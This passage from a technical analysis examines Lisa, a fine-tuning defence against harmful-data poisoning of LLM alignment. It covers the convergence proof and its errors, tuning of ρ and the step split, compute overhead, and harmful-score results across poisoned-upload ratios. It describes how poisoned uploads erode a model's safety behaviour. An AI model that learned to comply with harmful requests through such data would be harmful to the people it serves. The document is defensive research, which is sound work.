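| above 0, up to 1/2 | a bowl, like $x^2$ | eventually shrinks by a constant factor per cycle |
| between 1/2 and 1 | a flatter bowl, like $x^4$ | shrinks like $T^{-1/(4\theta-2)}$ |

For $\theta = 3/4$, the last bound shrinks like $1/T$. The corner case matters little in practice, because the gradient of a smooth function approaches zero near a minimum.

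### How the proof works

At the exact solution of each subproblem, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel:

$$\nabla f(\tilde w_{t+1}) = \rho\,(w_t - \tilde w_{t+1}), \qquad \nabla h(w_{t+1}) = \rho\,(\tilde w_{t+1} - w_{t+1}).$$

Adding the two equations gives

$$\nabla f(\tilde w_{t+1}) + \nabla h(w_{t+1}) = \rho\,(w_t - w_{t+1}).$$

The gradient sum is therefore $\rho$ times the movement of the user checkpoint over the last cycle. The remaining step is to show that this movement converges to zero.

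Each state picks the best value for its own copy of the weights, so $D$ can't rise in any cycle. The condition $\rho > L$ guarantees that it falls by a useful amount. An $L$-smooth loss can curve downwards by at most $L$, and the penalty adds an upward curvature of $\rho$, so each subproblem is a bowl with curvature of at least $\rho - L$. Moving a distance $d$ to the bottom of such a bowl lowers $D$ by at least $(\rho-L)d^2/2$. Over a whole cycle,

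$$D(\tilde w_{t+1}, w_{t+1}) \le D(\tilde w_t, w_t) - \frac{\rho - L}{2}\left(\lVert \tilde w_{t+1} - \tilde w_t\rVert^2 + \lVert w_{t+1} - w_t\rVert^2\right).$$

Since $D$ has a lower bound, it can only fall by a finite amount in total. The squared movements therefore have a finite sum, so the movements shrink to zero, and the gradient sum does too as a result.

To get the rates, let $r_t$ be the amount by which $D$ still exceeds its limit after cycle $t$. The KL property means that a large $r_t$ comes with a large gradient of $D$. That gradient is $\rho$ times the latest movement of the user checkpoint, and a large movement means a large drop in $D$. Putting these together gives

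$$r_{t-1} - r_t \ge \frac{\rho - L}{2\rho^2 c^2 (1-\theta)^2}\; r_t^{2\theta}.$$

If $\theta = 1/2$, each cycle removes at least a fixed proportion of what remains. With a larger $\theta$, that proportion shrinks as $r_t$ shrinks, so progress slows.

The printed proof reaches a slightly different inequality because of an indexing error. It evaluates the gradient of $D$ at cycle $t$ but inserts checkpoints from cycle $t+1$ into the gradients of $f$ and $h$. At the correct point, the user part of the gradient is zero, because the user state has just minimised $D$ over $w$. The alignment part is $\rho(w_{t-1} - w_t)$, because the alignment state used the older checkpoint $w_{t-1}$. This has the same form as the printed expression, one cycle earlier, and leads to the inequality above. All three rates still hold, with different constants. Attouch and colleagues evaluate the corresponding gradient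 correctly.

The proof also has smaller errors. It drops a factor of one half, and one of the theorems allows $\rho = L$, where the descent inequality no longer implies that the movements vanish.

### The two checkpoints can stay apart

Huang and colleagues describe the limit as a stationary point of the original problem, which was to minimise $f(w) + h(w)$ for a single model. But the theorem takes the gradient of $f$ at one checkpoint and the gradient of $h$ at the other. At the limit,

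$$\nabla f(\tilde w^*) = \rho\,(w^* - \tilde w^*) = -\nabla h(w^*).$$

If the two checkpoints coincide, both gradients are zero, so the model is at a stationary point of each loss separately. If the gradients from the two datasets still point in different directions, the checkpoints remain different, and the provider deploys only $w^*$.

In the one-parameter example, where the sum of the losses is lowest at $1/2$, an exact alignment state turns $w$ into $\rho w/(1+\rho)$, and an exact user state turns $\tilde w$ into $(1+\rho\tilde w)/(1+\rho)$. Repeating the two steps leads to

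$$\tilde w^* = \frac{\rho}{1+2\rho}, \qquad w^* = \frac{1+\rho}{1+2\rho}.$$

The distance from this limit shrinks by a factor of $(\rho/(1+\rho))^2$ per cycle.

| ρ | Alignment checkpoint | User checkpoint | Gradient of $f+h$ at the user checkpoint | Share of error left after each cycle | Cycles until 1% of the error is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 4 |
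| 10 | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 232 |

In every row, the theorem's gradient sum, $\tilde w^* + w^* - 1$, is zero, but the gradient of $f + h$ at the model the provider would deploy is nonzero.

The extreme case is $\rho = 0$, which is BSO with exact solutions. After one cycle, the alignment block is at 0, the user block is at 1, and both gradients are zero. The run has converged perfectly by the theorem's measure, but the deployed model is the same one that ordinary fine-tuning would have produced.

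A large $\rho$ does help to bring the two checkpoints together. The gradients at the limit cancel, so $L$-smoothness gives

$$\lVert \nabla f(w^*) + \nabla h(w^*)\rVert \le L\,\lVert w^* - \tilde w^*\rVert = \frac{L}{\rho}\,\lVert\nabla h(w^*)\rVert.$$

With a large $\rho$, the deployed model is therefore close to a stationary point of $f + h$. This bound follows from the same equations, although it isn't in the *Lisa* paper. It also fits the gradient norms measured on Llama2-7B, which came closer to zero as $\rho$ increased.

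Removing $\tilde w$ from $D$ shows what the deployed model minimises instead of $f + h$:

$$h(w) + \min_x\left[f(x) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert x - w\rVert^2\right].$$

The bracketed minimum is the Moreau envelope of $f$. It is low whenever some model near $w$ has a low alignment loss, even if $w$ itself doesn't. A provider could therefore have a safe alignment checkpoint and deploy a less safe model close to it.

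In the example, the envelope is $f(w)$ multiplied by $\rho/(1+\rho)$. At $\rho = 1$ the deployed model gives the alignment data half its proper weight, and at $\rho = 10$ it gives about 91%. If the provider deployed the alignment checkpoint instead, the user data's weight would be multiplied by the same factor.

### Convergence doesn't require a large ρ

The claim that a large $\rho$ is necessary rests on a multiplier in the theorem's bound,

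$$\frac{\sqrt 2\,\rho}{\sqrt{\rho - L}},$$

which grows without limit as $\rho$ falls towards $L$. Huang and colleagues infer that the gradient itself becomes unbounded. But this is an upper bound, and an infinite upper bound is compatible with any behaviour, including fast convergence.

In the example, $L = 1$. The multiplier is about 141 at $\rho = 1.0001$, and the theorem no longer applies at $\rho = 1$. The iteration still converges at $\rho = 1$. If $w$ starts at 0, the gradient sum is 0.5 after one cycle, 0.125 after two and 0.031 after three. The condition $\rho > L$ is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the example, the iteration converges for every positive $\rho$ because $\rho/(1+\rho)$ is always below 1, and it converges faster when $\rho$ is smaller.

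Raising $\rho$ above $2L$ weakens the theorem's guarantee if $c$ and $\theta$ stay the same, as they do in the example. Both the multiplier and the rate in the bound depend on $(\rho - L)/\rho^2$, which is highest at $\rho = 2L$.

Attouch and colleagues obtain convergence without requiring convexity or $\rho > L$, so convergence is not limited to easy examples like this one, whose losses are convex while a language model's are not. Their algorithm includes a "cost to move", which can be very small and which Lisa leaves out. With this term included, each new value must score at least as well as staying put, so $D$ falls by at least the size of the term, whatever $\rho$ is.

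The condition $\rho > L$ is still useful because it also makes each subproblem convex, with a single lowest point that gradient descent can find. With a weaker penalty, a non-convex subproblem may have several low points, and training may settle in one that isn't the lowest.

### What older theory adds

Mathematicians studied this kind of alternation long before Lisa. Minimising a loss plus a squared distance from the current point is known as a proximal step, and an exact Lisa cycle is one proximal step for $f$ followed by one for $h$. In 2005, Bauschke, Combettes and Reich, in *The asymptotic behavior of the composition of two resolvents*, analysed a general version of this scheme and applied it to alternating minimisation. (A resolvent is the general form of a proximal step.)

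*Compositions and Averages of Two Resolvents* (Wang and Bauschke, 2010) gives results for convex losses that translate directly to Lisa. The alternation converges whenever it has a fixed point, however small $\rho$ is. The pairs of points it can converge to are exactly the minimisers of the two-copy function $D$. The gap between the two points is the same in every such pair.

In one of their examples, the two sets are a disc of radius 1 centred at $(0,2)$ and the horizontal axis, which don't touch. From any starting point, the process moves to the nearest point of the disc, then to the nearest point of the axis, and repeats. The two points approach $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and the gap between them never shrinks below one unit. If the disc and the axis overlapped, the process would converge to a point in both.

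Likewise, if one set of weights minimises both losses, $f$ and $h$, the gap closes and the limit minimises both. A large model might come close to this, even with a poisoned upload. The theorem's conclusion would then hold for a single model, but that model could still answer new harmful requests.

Federated learning researchers have discussed a similar issue with FedProx. In *FedSplit*, Pathak and Wainwright (2020) proved that even with exact proximal steps and no noise, FedProx can converge to a model that isn't stationary for the sum of the devices' losses. Their counterexample is ordinary least-squares regression. FedProx's fixed point is instead stationary for a sum in which every loss is replaced by its Moreau envelope. Lisa's deployed model is also stationary for a modified sum, but one in which only $f$ is replaced by its envelope.

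Malekmohammadi, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* that this result depends on keeping the penalty fixed. The step size is the inverse of the penalty, $\eta_t = 1/\rho_t$. If the losses are convex and the step size shrinks so that its sum over all cycles is infinite but the sum of its squares is finite, a weighted average of the models converges to a minimiser of the original sum of losses. A penalty that grows in proportion to the cycle number meets both step-size conditions.

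A provider could do the same in Lisa by setting $\rho_t = t$ in cycle $t$. The small early values let the model learn quickly, and the larger later values pull the two checkpoints together. In the one-parameter example, with exact solutions and $w$ starting at 0, this schedule puts the user checkpoint at 0.522 after 20 cycles and 0.505 after 100. The checkpoint would settle at 0.524 with $\rho$ fixed at 10, or at 0.667 with $\rho$ fixed at 1.

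This is promising but unproven for language models. When Malekmohammadi and colleagues trained a small image classifier, which is a non-convex problem, they got the best results with larger step sizes, meaning weaker penalties. This surprised them because their theory for convex problems suggested the opposite.

### Exact solutions and real training blocks

The numbers of steps, $K_1$ and $K_2$, don't appear in the theorem or its proof. Both assume that each state reaches the exact minimum of its subproblem, so splits of 900/100 and 100/900 have the same limit. The theorem therefore can't explain why BSO protects less when alignment gets few steps, or why the proximal term helps then, although Huang and colleagues introduced the term to solve this problem.

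In the one-parameter example, blocks as run in practice stop well short of the exact solution to their subproblem. With $\rho = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.001, 100 steps cover 18% of the distance to that solution, and 900 steps cover 83%. The next table compares where the user checkpoint settles.

| Training at ρ = 1 | User checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 900/100 split | 0.19 |
| Both subproblems solved exactly | 0.67 |
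| 100/900 split | 0.89 |

A better theorem would have to include the step counts. Pathak and Wainwright show that in federated learning without a penalty, when each device takes several gradient steps per round, the limit depends on the gradients at every intermediate point, not just at the final model. Malekmohammadi and colleagues found that for quadratic losses and small learning rates, the error depends almost entirely on the learning rate multiplied by one less than the number of steps. Attouch and colleagues leave inexact solutions to future research, so Huang and colleagues couldn't rely on them for such a result.

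The optimiser also differs from what the proof assumes. With the *Lisa* settings, AdamW can move each trainable parameter by only about 0.001 in an alignment block of 100 steps, so the block can't reach the exact solution if it is further away than that. Each gradient also comes from only five examples, which makes it noisy. With a constant learning rate, this noise keeps the weights moving, so their movements would level off above zero instead of shrinking to zero as in the proof. ALRIGHT's guarantee allows for noisy steps and applies to a single set of weights, but only in a convex softmax model.

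A provider also can't check whether $\rho > L$, because nobody knows $L$ for a language model. With LoRA, a single value may not exist. For example, the smallest possible adapter has one number $b$ and one number $a$. If the loss is $\log(1+e^{-ba})$, the curvature in the direction of $b$ at $b = 0$ is $a^2/4$, which grows without limit as $a$ grows. No constant $L$ therefore works for all weights, although one exists if the weights stay within a bounded region. Huang and colleagues use $\rho = 1$ by default and don't estimate $L$, so the theorem gives no reason to think that 1 is large enough or that a smaller value would fail.

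The optimality equations give the provider a practical way to check whether the theorem applies. After an alignment block, the provider can compute the gradient of the alignment loss over a large sample and compare it with $\rho(w_{\text{start}} - w_{\text{end}})$, where $w_{\text{start}}$ and $w_{\text{end}}$ are the weights at the start and end of the block. The two are equal if the block has solved its subproblem, so a large mismatch on a real job would show that the theorem doesn't describe that job. In the example with a 100/900 split and $\rho = 1$, the gradient is 0.81 and the other quantity is 0.08, so the alignment block stops far short of its solution. The figures for the user block are much closer, at −0.11 and −0.08.

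## Choosing the step split and proximal strength, and what they cost

The convergence theorem is little help in choosing $\rho$ or the step split, so a provider has to set both through trial runs. Huang and colleagues varied each in turn, and later groups picked their own values when they used Lisa as a baseline.

### Varying ρ on film reviews

The first sweep used Llama2-7B, a 100/900 split and the usual SST-2 upload, with 10% harmful data.

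| ρ | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 95.41 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 95.87 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 96.33 |
| 0.5 | 41.7 | 95.87 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 95.07 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 94.61 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 94.50 |

The penalty makes no clear difference for $\rho$ up to 0.1. About half of the total fall in harmful score comes between $\rho = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 10$, the model is only 2.4 points worse than the aligned model was before fine-tuning, which is about one standard error.

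The penalty only slightly reduces accuracy on the customer's task. At $\rho = 10$, the model gets eight fewer of the 872 test sentences right than with no penalty, a drop of 0.91 points. Raising $\rho$ from the default of 1 to 10 lowers the harmful score by 4.6 points, and the model gets five more sentences wrong, so on this evidence the default is too low.

But the sweep stops at 10, before accuracy collapses. It must eventually do so, because an infinite penalty would leave the original aligned model unchanged, and that model can't do the task. Film reviews are also a very forgiving test, as the mathematics results show.

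### Splits, and why mathematics suffers more

Huang and colleagues then kept $\rho$ at its default and varied the split, on both SST-2 and GSM8K.

| Split (alignment/user) | SST-2 harmful score | SST-2 accuracy (%) | GSM8K harmful score | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000/0 | 33.8 | 3.56 | 33.8 | 4.3 |
| 900/100 | 35.3 | 94.61 | 35.5 | 18.7 |
| 700/300 | 37.1 | 94.50 | 35.3 | 18.2 |
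| 500/500 | 37.9 | 94.38 | 35.4 | 17.3 |
| 300/700 | 39.6 | 94.72 | 35.5 | 15.3 |
| 100/900 | 40.9 | 95.07 | 34.9 | 14.3 |
| 0/1000 | 32.0 | 86.01 | 34.0 | 4.2 |

On SST-2, the harmful score rises by 5.6 points between 900/100 and 100/900, about half the rise in plain BSO. Accuracy hardly changes.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the harmful score stays near 35 for every split, while accuracy falls from 18.7% to 14.3% as the user blocks get longer. These results don't fit the trend Huang and colleagues describe for both tasks, in which more user steps raise both the harmful score and accuracy until the split becomes extreme.

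The bottom row is the best clue to why mathematics suffers more. With a 0/1000 split, training never switches datasets, so the checkpoint never moves and the penalty holds the model near its aligned weights for the whole job. The model still learns to label 86% of the reviews correctly, but it gets only 4.2% on GSM8K, compared with 4.3% for a model that never trained on the task. So at $\rho = 1$, the model can move far enough from its starting weights to learn to label reviews, but not far enough to learn to solve these problems. This makes sense, since labeling a review only requires choosing between two words, while solving a mathematics problem requires a chain of correct steps.

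A model that learns mathematics under this penalty therefore has to move in stages, from one checkpoint to the next. This may also explain why accuracy falls as the user blocks get longer. If each job ran for 50,000 user steps, plus the alignment steps, a 900/100 job would have 500 cycles and a 100/900 job only 56, so the 100/900 job would have far fewer chances to move the checkpoint.

If the total was instead fixed at 50,000 steps, every split had 50 cycles and this explanation fails. AdamW could then be responsible. A long alignment block with small gradients shrinks its running average of squared gradients, which makes the next user steps larger. After 900 alignment steps, the first user steps could be about 1.6 times as large as they would otherwise be. Nobody has tested either explanation.

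The size of the effect is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues report 17.9% instead of 14.3% for what seems to be the same 100/900 job. That gap is almost as large as the whole trend, although accuracy falls from each of the five splits to the next.

The customer loses a larger share of the benefit of fine-tuning than is apparent from the raw scores. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 22.1% on GSM8K, 17.8 points above the untrained level. The 100/900 model achieved 56% of that improvement and the 900/100 model 81%.

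### What later groups chose

*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used a 10/90 split with $\rho = 10$. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried $\rho$ at 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and chose 0.1 as the best balance between safety and performance on the customer's task. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for its Lisa runs, but not $\rho$ or the split.

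| Group | Trained weights | Learning rate | Split | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | LoRA, rank 8 | 0.00001 | 100/900 | 1 |
| Ham and colleagues | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00001 on GSM8K | 10/90 | 10 |
| An and colleagues | all weights | 0.00002 | not stated | 0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LoRA, rank 8 | 0.00005 | not stated | not stated |

The chosen values of $\rho$ differ by a factor of 100. Much of this difference probably comes from the training set-up rather than from disagreement about how strong the penalty should be.

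One reason is that the penalty has less time to build up in a short block. At a fixed learning rate, the balance between the two datasets in the one-parameter example depends almost entirely on $\rho$ times the block length. User data counts 6.2 times as much as alignment data both with $\rho = 1$ and a 100/900 split and with $\rho = 10$ and a 10/90 split. The setting that Ham and colleagues chose is therefore nearly equivalent to the default in this example, even though its $\rho$ is ten times as large.

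The number of trained weights also matters, because training more weights spreads the loss gradient more thinly. Suppose the whole gradient has length 1. Spread evenly over the 4.2 million weights in a small adapter, it gives each weight a gradient of about 0.0005, which the penalty's pull matches after about 50 AdamW steps at $\rho = 1$. Spread evenly over all seven billion weights of the model, it gives each one about 0.000012. At the learning rate An and colleagues used, the pull would match that in less than one step at $\rho = 1$ and in about six at $\rho = 0.1$. Real gradients are less even and vary in length, but the calculation shows why a group that trains all the weights might need a much smaller $\rho$.

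Ham and colleagues published their own sweep, on Llama 3 8B Instruct and a GSM8K upload of 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

| ρ | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| 0.1 | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| 1 | 55.8 | 69.1 |
| 10 | 26.8 | 69.1 |
| 20 | 28.9 | 70.8 |

Here the harmful score completes half of its total drop by a $\rho$ of about 1.6, compared with about 0.4 in the SST-2 sweep. Shorter blocks would shift the curve in this direction, but the model, adapter and task also changed. A provider that used the *Lisa* paper's $\rho = 1$ in this set-up would have got twice the harmful score obtained at $\rho = 10$.

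Accuracy doesn't fall as $\rho$ rises in this sweep, which seems to contradict the GSM8K results for Llama2-7B. But the model in the sweep could already solve 62.8% of the problems before fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning raised that only to 68.4%, so there was little learning for a strong penalty to prevent. The sweep doesn't show that a model could still learn an unfamiliar task at $\rho = 10$.

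Settings outside Lisa can matter just as much. An and colleagues tested a warm-up, which starts with a very low learning rate and raises it over the first few steps. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 purely harmful examples for about 50 steps. A warm-up of 10 steps, about a fifth of the training, cut the share of harmful requests that the model trained with Lisa complied with from 60.9% to 17.8%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the share stayed at about 87%. (The paper's text describes the change in the opposite direction, but the table agrees with the paper's main results, which come from runs without warm-up.) Comparisons of Lisa's scores between papers therefore need to account for the warm-up as well as $\rho$.

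### A tuning order

A provider can tune these settings on simulated uploads, made by mixing its own harmful examples into data for a typical task. It should include the hardest task that customers are likely to bring, because an easy one like SST-2 would approve almost any $\rho$. A sensible order is:

1. Measure accuracy and harmful score for the aligned model before fine-tuning, and again after ordinary fine-tuning. These are the reference points for everything else.
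2. Keep the number of user steps that ordinary fine-tuning needed. Give alignment about a tenth of the total, and make the blocks short enough for at least 20 cycles, as in the *Lisa* experiments.
3. Vary $\rho$ in factors of ten, then more finely around the best value. Choose the largest $\rho$ that keeps accuracy acceptable on the hardest task.
4. Increase the share of alignment steps only if the harmful score is still too high.

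The block length should be set before $\rho$ because changing the length later changes the effect of the penalty. For example, going from 100/900 steps to 10/90 without changing $\rho$ would weaken the penalty about as much as dividing $\rho$ by ten.

The share of alignment steps is the last setting to adjust because raising it requires more alignment steps. On SST-2, going from 100 alignment steps and 900 user-data steps to 500 of each lowered the harmful score by 3.0 points and accuracy by 0.7. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 5 lowered the harmful score more, by 3.8 points, and accuracy less, by 0.5, without adding any alignment steps. GSM8K may be an exception, because longer alignment blocks coincided with better accuracy there. A provider with a similar task should still try shorter blocks or a smaller $\rho$ first, since neither adds steps.

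During a run, a rising alignment loss is a sign that the penalty is too weak or that alignment gets too few steps. The provider should measure this loss at the end of each user block, when the damage is greatest, and on alignment examples that the model hasn't trained on. The loss on memorised examples can stay low even as the model becomes less safe on new requests.

The opposite problem is accuracy that stays near the untrained model's, which means the penalty is too strong or the job has too few cycles for the weights to move far enough. The harmful score can't reveal this failure. In the 0/1000 run on GSM8K, the model learned nothing, yet its harmful score of 34.0 looked excellent.

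Measuring how far the weights move in each user block is another check that takes little compute. If they have moved as far after 100 steps as after 900, the penalty has already stopped them and the other 800 steps do little. The provider could then shorten the block and use the saved steps for more cycles.

Real customers' jobs will vary in size and difficulty, so a single $\rho$ won't suit all of them. A provider could store a few tuned settings, such as one for short classification jobs and one for long reasoning jobs. It shouldn't tune $\rho$ on the customer's accuracy alone. That accuracy doesn't reveal whether the upload is poisoned, so the search would tend to favor weak penalties.

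### Time and memory per step

Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 training steps of each method on an H100 GPU.

| Method | Time for 1,000 steps (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 115.53 | 47.97 |
| BSO | 119.22 | 50.85 |
| Lisa | 125.11 | 51.11 |

Lisa took 8.3% longer than ordinary fine-tuning and 4.9% longer than BSO. The extra time over BSO is spent computing the penalty, and it depends on the number of trained weights, not the length of the examples. A step on five short film reviews takes about 0.12 seconds, so computing the penalty takes up a fairly large share of it. That share should be smaller with longer documents or bigger batches. A provider can skip the penalty's own backward pass by adding $\rho(w - \text{checkpoint})$ directly to the gradient.

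BSO has no penalty to compute, so its extra 3.69 seconds may come from the alignment data, where safe answers to harmful requests are usually longer than the one-word answers in SST-2. If the 100 alignment steps account for the whole difference, each takes about a third longer than a user step.

The stored checkpoint seems to explain little of Lisa's extra 3.14 GB of memory, although Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to it. BSO needs no checkpoint, yet it uses 2.88 GB more than ordinary fine-tuning, which is 92% of Lisa's increase. A copy of a small adapter takes about 0.02 GB, much less than even the remaining 0.26 GB.

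The rest of the extra memory may come from the way the trainer handles two datasets, in which case better code could remove it. Longer alignment examples seem a less likely cause, because the VLGuard baseline also trained on alignment examples, mixed into the user data, and used only 48.48 GB.

The checkpoint takes a lot of memory in full fine-tuning. A copy of seven billion weights takes 14 GB at 16-bit precision and 28 GB at 32-bit. The provider could keep the copy in CPU memory, but would then have to move it to the GPU at every step.

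### The full bill

The 8.3% figure is the full overhead only if alignment steps replace some of the customer's 20,000 steps. If the provider keeps all 20,000, the alignment steps add more training time. The next table gives the total, calculated from the measured times.

| Job | Total steps | Time (minutes) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20,000 | 38.5 | – |
| Lisa 100/900, 18,000 user steps | 20,000 | 41.7 | 8% |
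| BSO 100/900 | 22,222 | 44.2 | 15% |
| Lisa 100/900 | 22,222 | 46.3 | 20% |
| Lisa 300/700 | 28,571 | 59.6 | 55% |
| Lisa 500/500 | 40,000 | 83.4 | 117% |
| Lisa 900/100 | 200,000 | 417.0 | 983% |

A 100/900 job takes about a fifth longer than ordinary fine-tuning, and most of the extra time comes from the additional steps rather than the penalty. A 500/500 split takes more than twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. These estimates assume that a step takes the same time whatever the split. If alignment steps take a third longer, the extra time for 500/500 would be closer to 140%.

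Tuning takes comparatively little compute. A sweep over seven values of $\rho$ at 100/900 would take about five and a half GPU-hours on a job of this size, plus the time to generate and score the test answers. The provider would run the sweep once per type of job.

### A cost for every customer

At 7.8 additional minutes per job, the provider would need about 130 more GPU-hours to serve 1,000 customers. Huang and colleagues list this recurring extra computation as Lisa's main limitation. They think a defence in the alignment stage would be more desirable in principle, though technically harder.

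Ham and colleagues measured a much higher overhead. They ran several defences on an A100 GPU with the same small upload and recorded the total time and peak memory. Their own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, needs two adapters that the provider trains in advance. One makes the model comply with harmful requests during fine-tuning, so that it learns little from harmful user data. The provider then removes this adapter, and the other one strengthens refusals. The last column of the table scales the measured times up to 1,000 customers.

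| Method | One-off preparation (min) | Time per customer (min) | Memory while fine-tuning (GB) | GPU-hours for 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 3.93 | 39.11 | 66 |
| SafeInstruct | 0 | 4.21 | 39.47 | 70 |
| Antidote | 0 | 6.04 | 39.11 | 101 |
| Lisa | 0 | 11.42 | 40.86 | 190 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 30.04 | 4.18 | 39.11 | 70 |

Ham and colleagues found that Lisa took 2.9 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, whereas *Lisa* reports 1.08 times. They don't explain the difference. Even if the alignment steps were added to the user steps instead of replacing some of them, a 10/90 split would increase the number of steps by only 11%, so each step would still have to take about 2.6 times as long as an ordinary one.

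The adapter's size could be part of the reason. At rank 32 on five matrices in each layer, it has about 70 million trainable parameters, roughly 17 times as many as the small adapter in the earlier examples, and the time needed to compute the penalty grows with that number. But if the time per parameter was the same as in the *Lisa* measurements, the penalty would add only about a tenth of a second per step, which is unlikely to triple the total. The implementation may also have been inefficient. A provider should therefore time Lisa in its own training code before relying on either figure.

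Lisa needed only slightly more memory in both tests, 6.5% more for Huang and colleagues and 4.5% more for Ham and colleagues. AsFT, a defence that penalises weight changes in directions it identifies as unsafe, was far more demanding than Lisa, taking 203 minutes per customer and 119 GB of memory.

SafeInstruct, a form of plain mixing, has the lowest overhead of the alternatives in the table. With 100 safety examples added to an upload of 1,000, it took 7% longer than ordinary fine-tuning and used almost no extra memory. Buffer-and-Reinforce prepares adapters in advance, and by these figures its total overhead is lower than Lisa's from the fifth customer onwards.

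A defence applied once, in the alignment stage, is less adaptable, though, and *Antibody* warns that it may fail at high learning rates and in long jobs. With Lisa, the provider can raise $\rho$ or add alignment steps for such a job, which limits the added drawbacks to that job.

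## The authors' results as the share of harmful data rises

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama2-7B on 5,000 examples, mostly SST-2 film reviews, with a growing share of harmful BeaverTails examples. BSO and Lisa both used a 100/900 split, and Lisa used $\rho = 1$. The table shows the harmful score at each harmful ratio and the accuracy averaged over all five ratios.

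| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 95.32 |
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 94.47 |
| VLGuard | 33.8 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 95.34 |
| BSO | 34.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.6 | 95.18 |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 94.75 |

Lisa had the lowest harmful score whenever the upload contained harmful data. It lowered accuracy by an average of 0.57 points, or about five of the 872 test reviews. On clean data it made no difference, because ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews did almost no damage.

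Vaccine hardens the model before fine-tuning, and it gave the safest model on clean data. With 5% harmful data its advantage had gone.

VLGuard, which mixes alignment data into the upload, beat BSO at every ratio, but the comparison slightly favours VLGuard. It added 1,000 alignment examples, so over 20 epochs the model trained on 20,000 alignment examples, counting repeats. BSO would use only half as many in 2,000 alignment steps. Three of the BSO scores may also be copying errors.

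### How much of the damage Lisa prevents

The aligned model scored 33.9 before any fine-tuning, so no defence that merely preserves its safety could score much lower. A fairer measure is the share of the added harm that a defence prevents:

$$\frac{\text{score with ordinary fine-tuning} - \text{score with the defence}}{\text{score with ordinary fine-tuning} - 33.9}$$

At 10% harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning added 17.7 points and Lisa added 6.3, so Lisa prevented 11.4 of the 17.7 points, or 64%.

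| Harmful ratio | Points added by ordinary fine-tuning | Prevented by VLGuard | Prevented by BSO | Prevented by Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.2 | 47% | 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 17.7 | 44% | 15% | 64% |
| 20% | 18.6 | 27% | 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 19.7 | 22% | 15% | 51% |

As the share of harmful data in the user's upload rises, Lisa trains on fewer alignment examples for each harmful one. With 100 alignment steps and 900 user-data steps per cycle, and batches of five, each cycle has 500 alignment examples. It also has about 225 harmful examples when 5% of the upload is harmful, and about 1,350 when 30% is.

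Huang and colleagues extended the test to uploads that were entirely harmful. Lisa's score hardly rose once the share of harmful data passed 30%. It was 44.4 at 50% and 44.1 at 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.6 at 100%, so Lisa still prevented 45% of the added harm.

Ordinary fine-tuning also reached a plateau, so this one is less impressive than it looks. The score under ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 53.6, about 20 points above that of an undamaged model.

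With 10% harmful data, Lisa prevented most of the added harm, but the model still wasn't safe. It gave flagged answers to 402 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, compared with 516 after ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the remaining harm was there before the customer's job started, when the model gave 339 flagged answers.

### Other models and tasks

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 10% harmful data on two other models and three other tasks. One of the models, OPT-2.7B, is older and smaller. AG News, one of the tasks, involves sorting news. For AlpacaEval, another of the tasks, the model trained on 700 general instructions, mostly with answers by GPT-4. ChatGPT then judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

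| Model and task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, Lisa | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, Lisa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, GSM8K | 53.8 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 52.3 | 36.8 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 46.9 | 36.7 | 24.3 | 28.0 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 93.92 | 95.99 |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 52.4 | 40.5 | 91.90 | 89.60 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 38.5 | 33.1 | 45.63 | 41.35 |

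The harmful score fell in every case, by between 5 and 19 points. It fell most for OPT, which also lost the most accuracy on math problems. OPT solved 6.6% of the 1,000 problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.4% with Lisa, so it was safe partly because it had learned so little. With BSO it solved 7.4%, which suggests that the penalty caused the loss of accuracy.

Mistral unexpectedly got better at mathematics with Lisa. The gain of 3.7 points is a little under two standard errors, so it could be luck, or the penalty may have reduced overfitting during 50 passes through the same problems. The alignment stage had already lowered Mistral's score by far more than 3.7 points. A version that skipped alignment solved 34.6% of the problems after fine-tuning.

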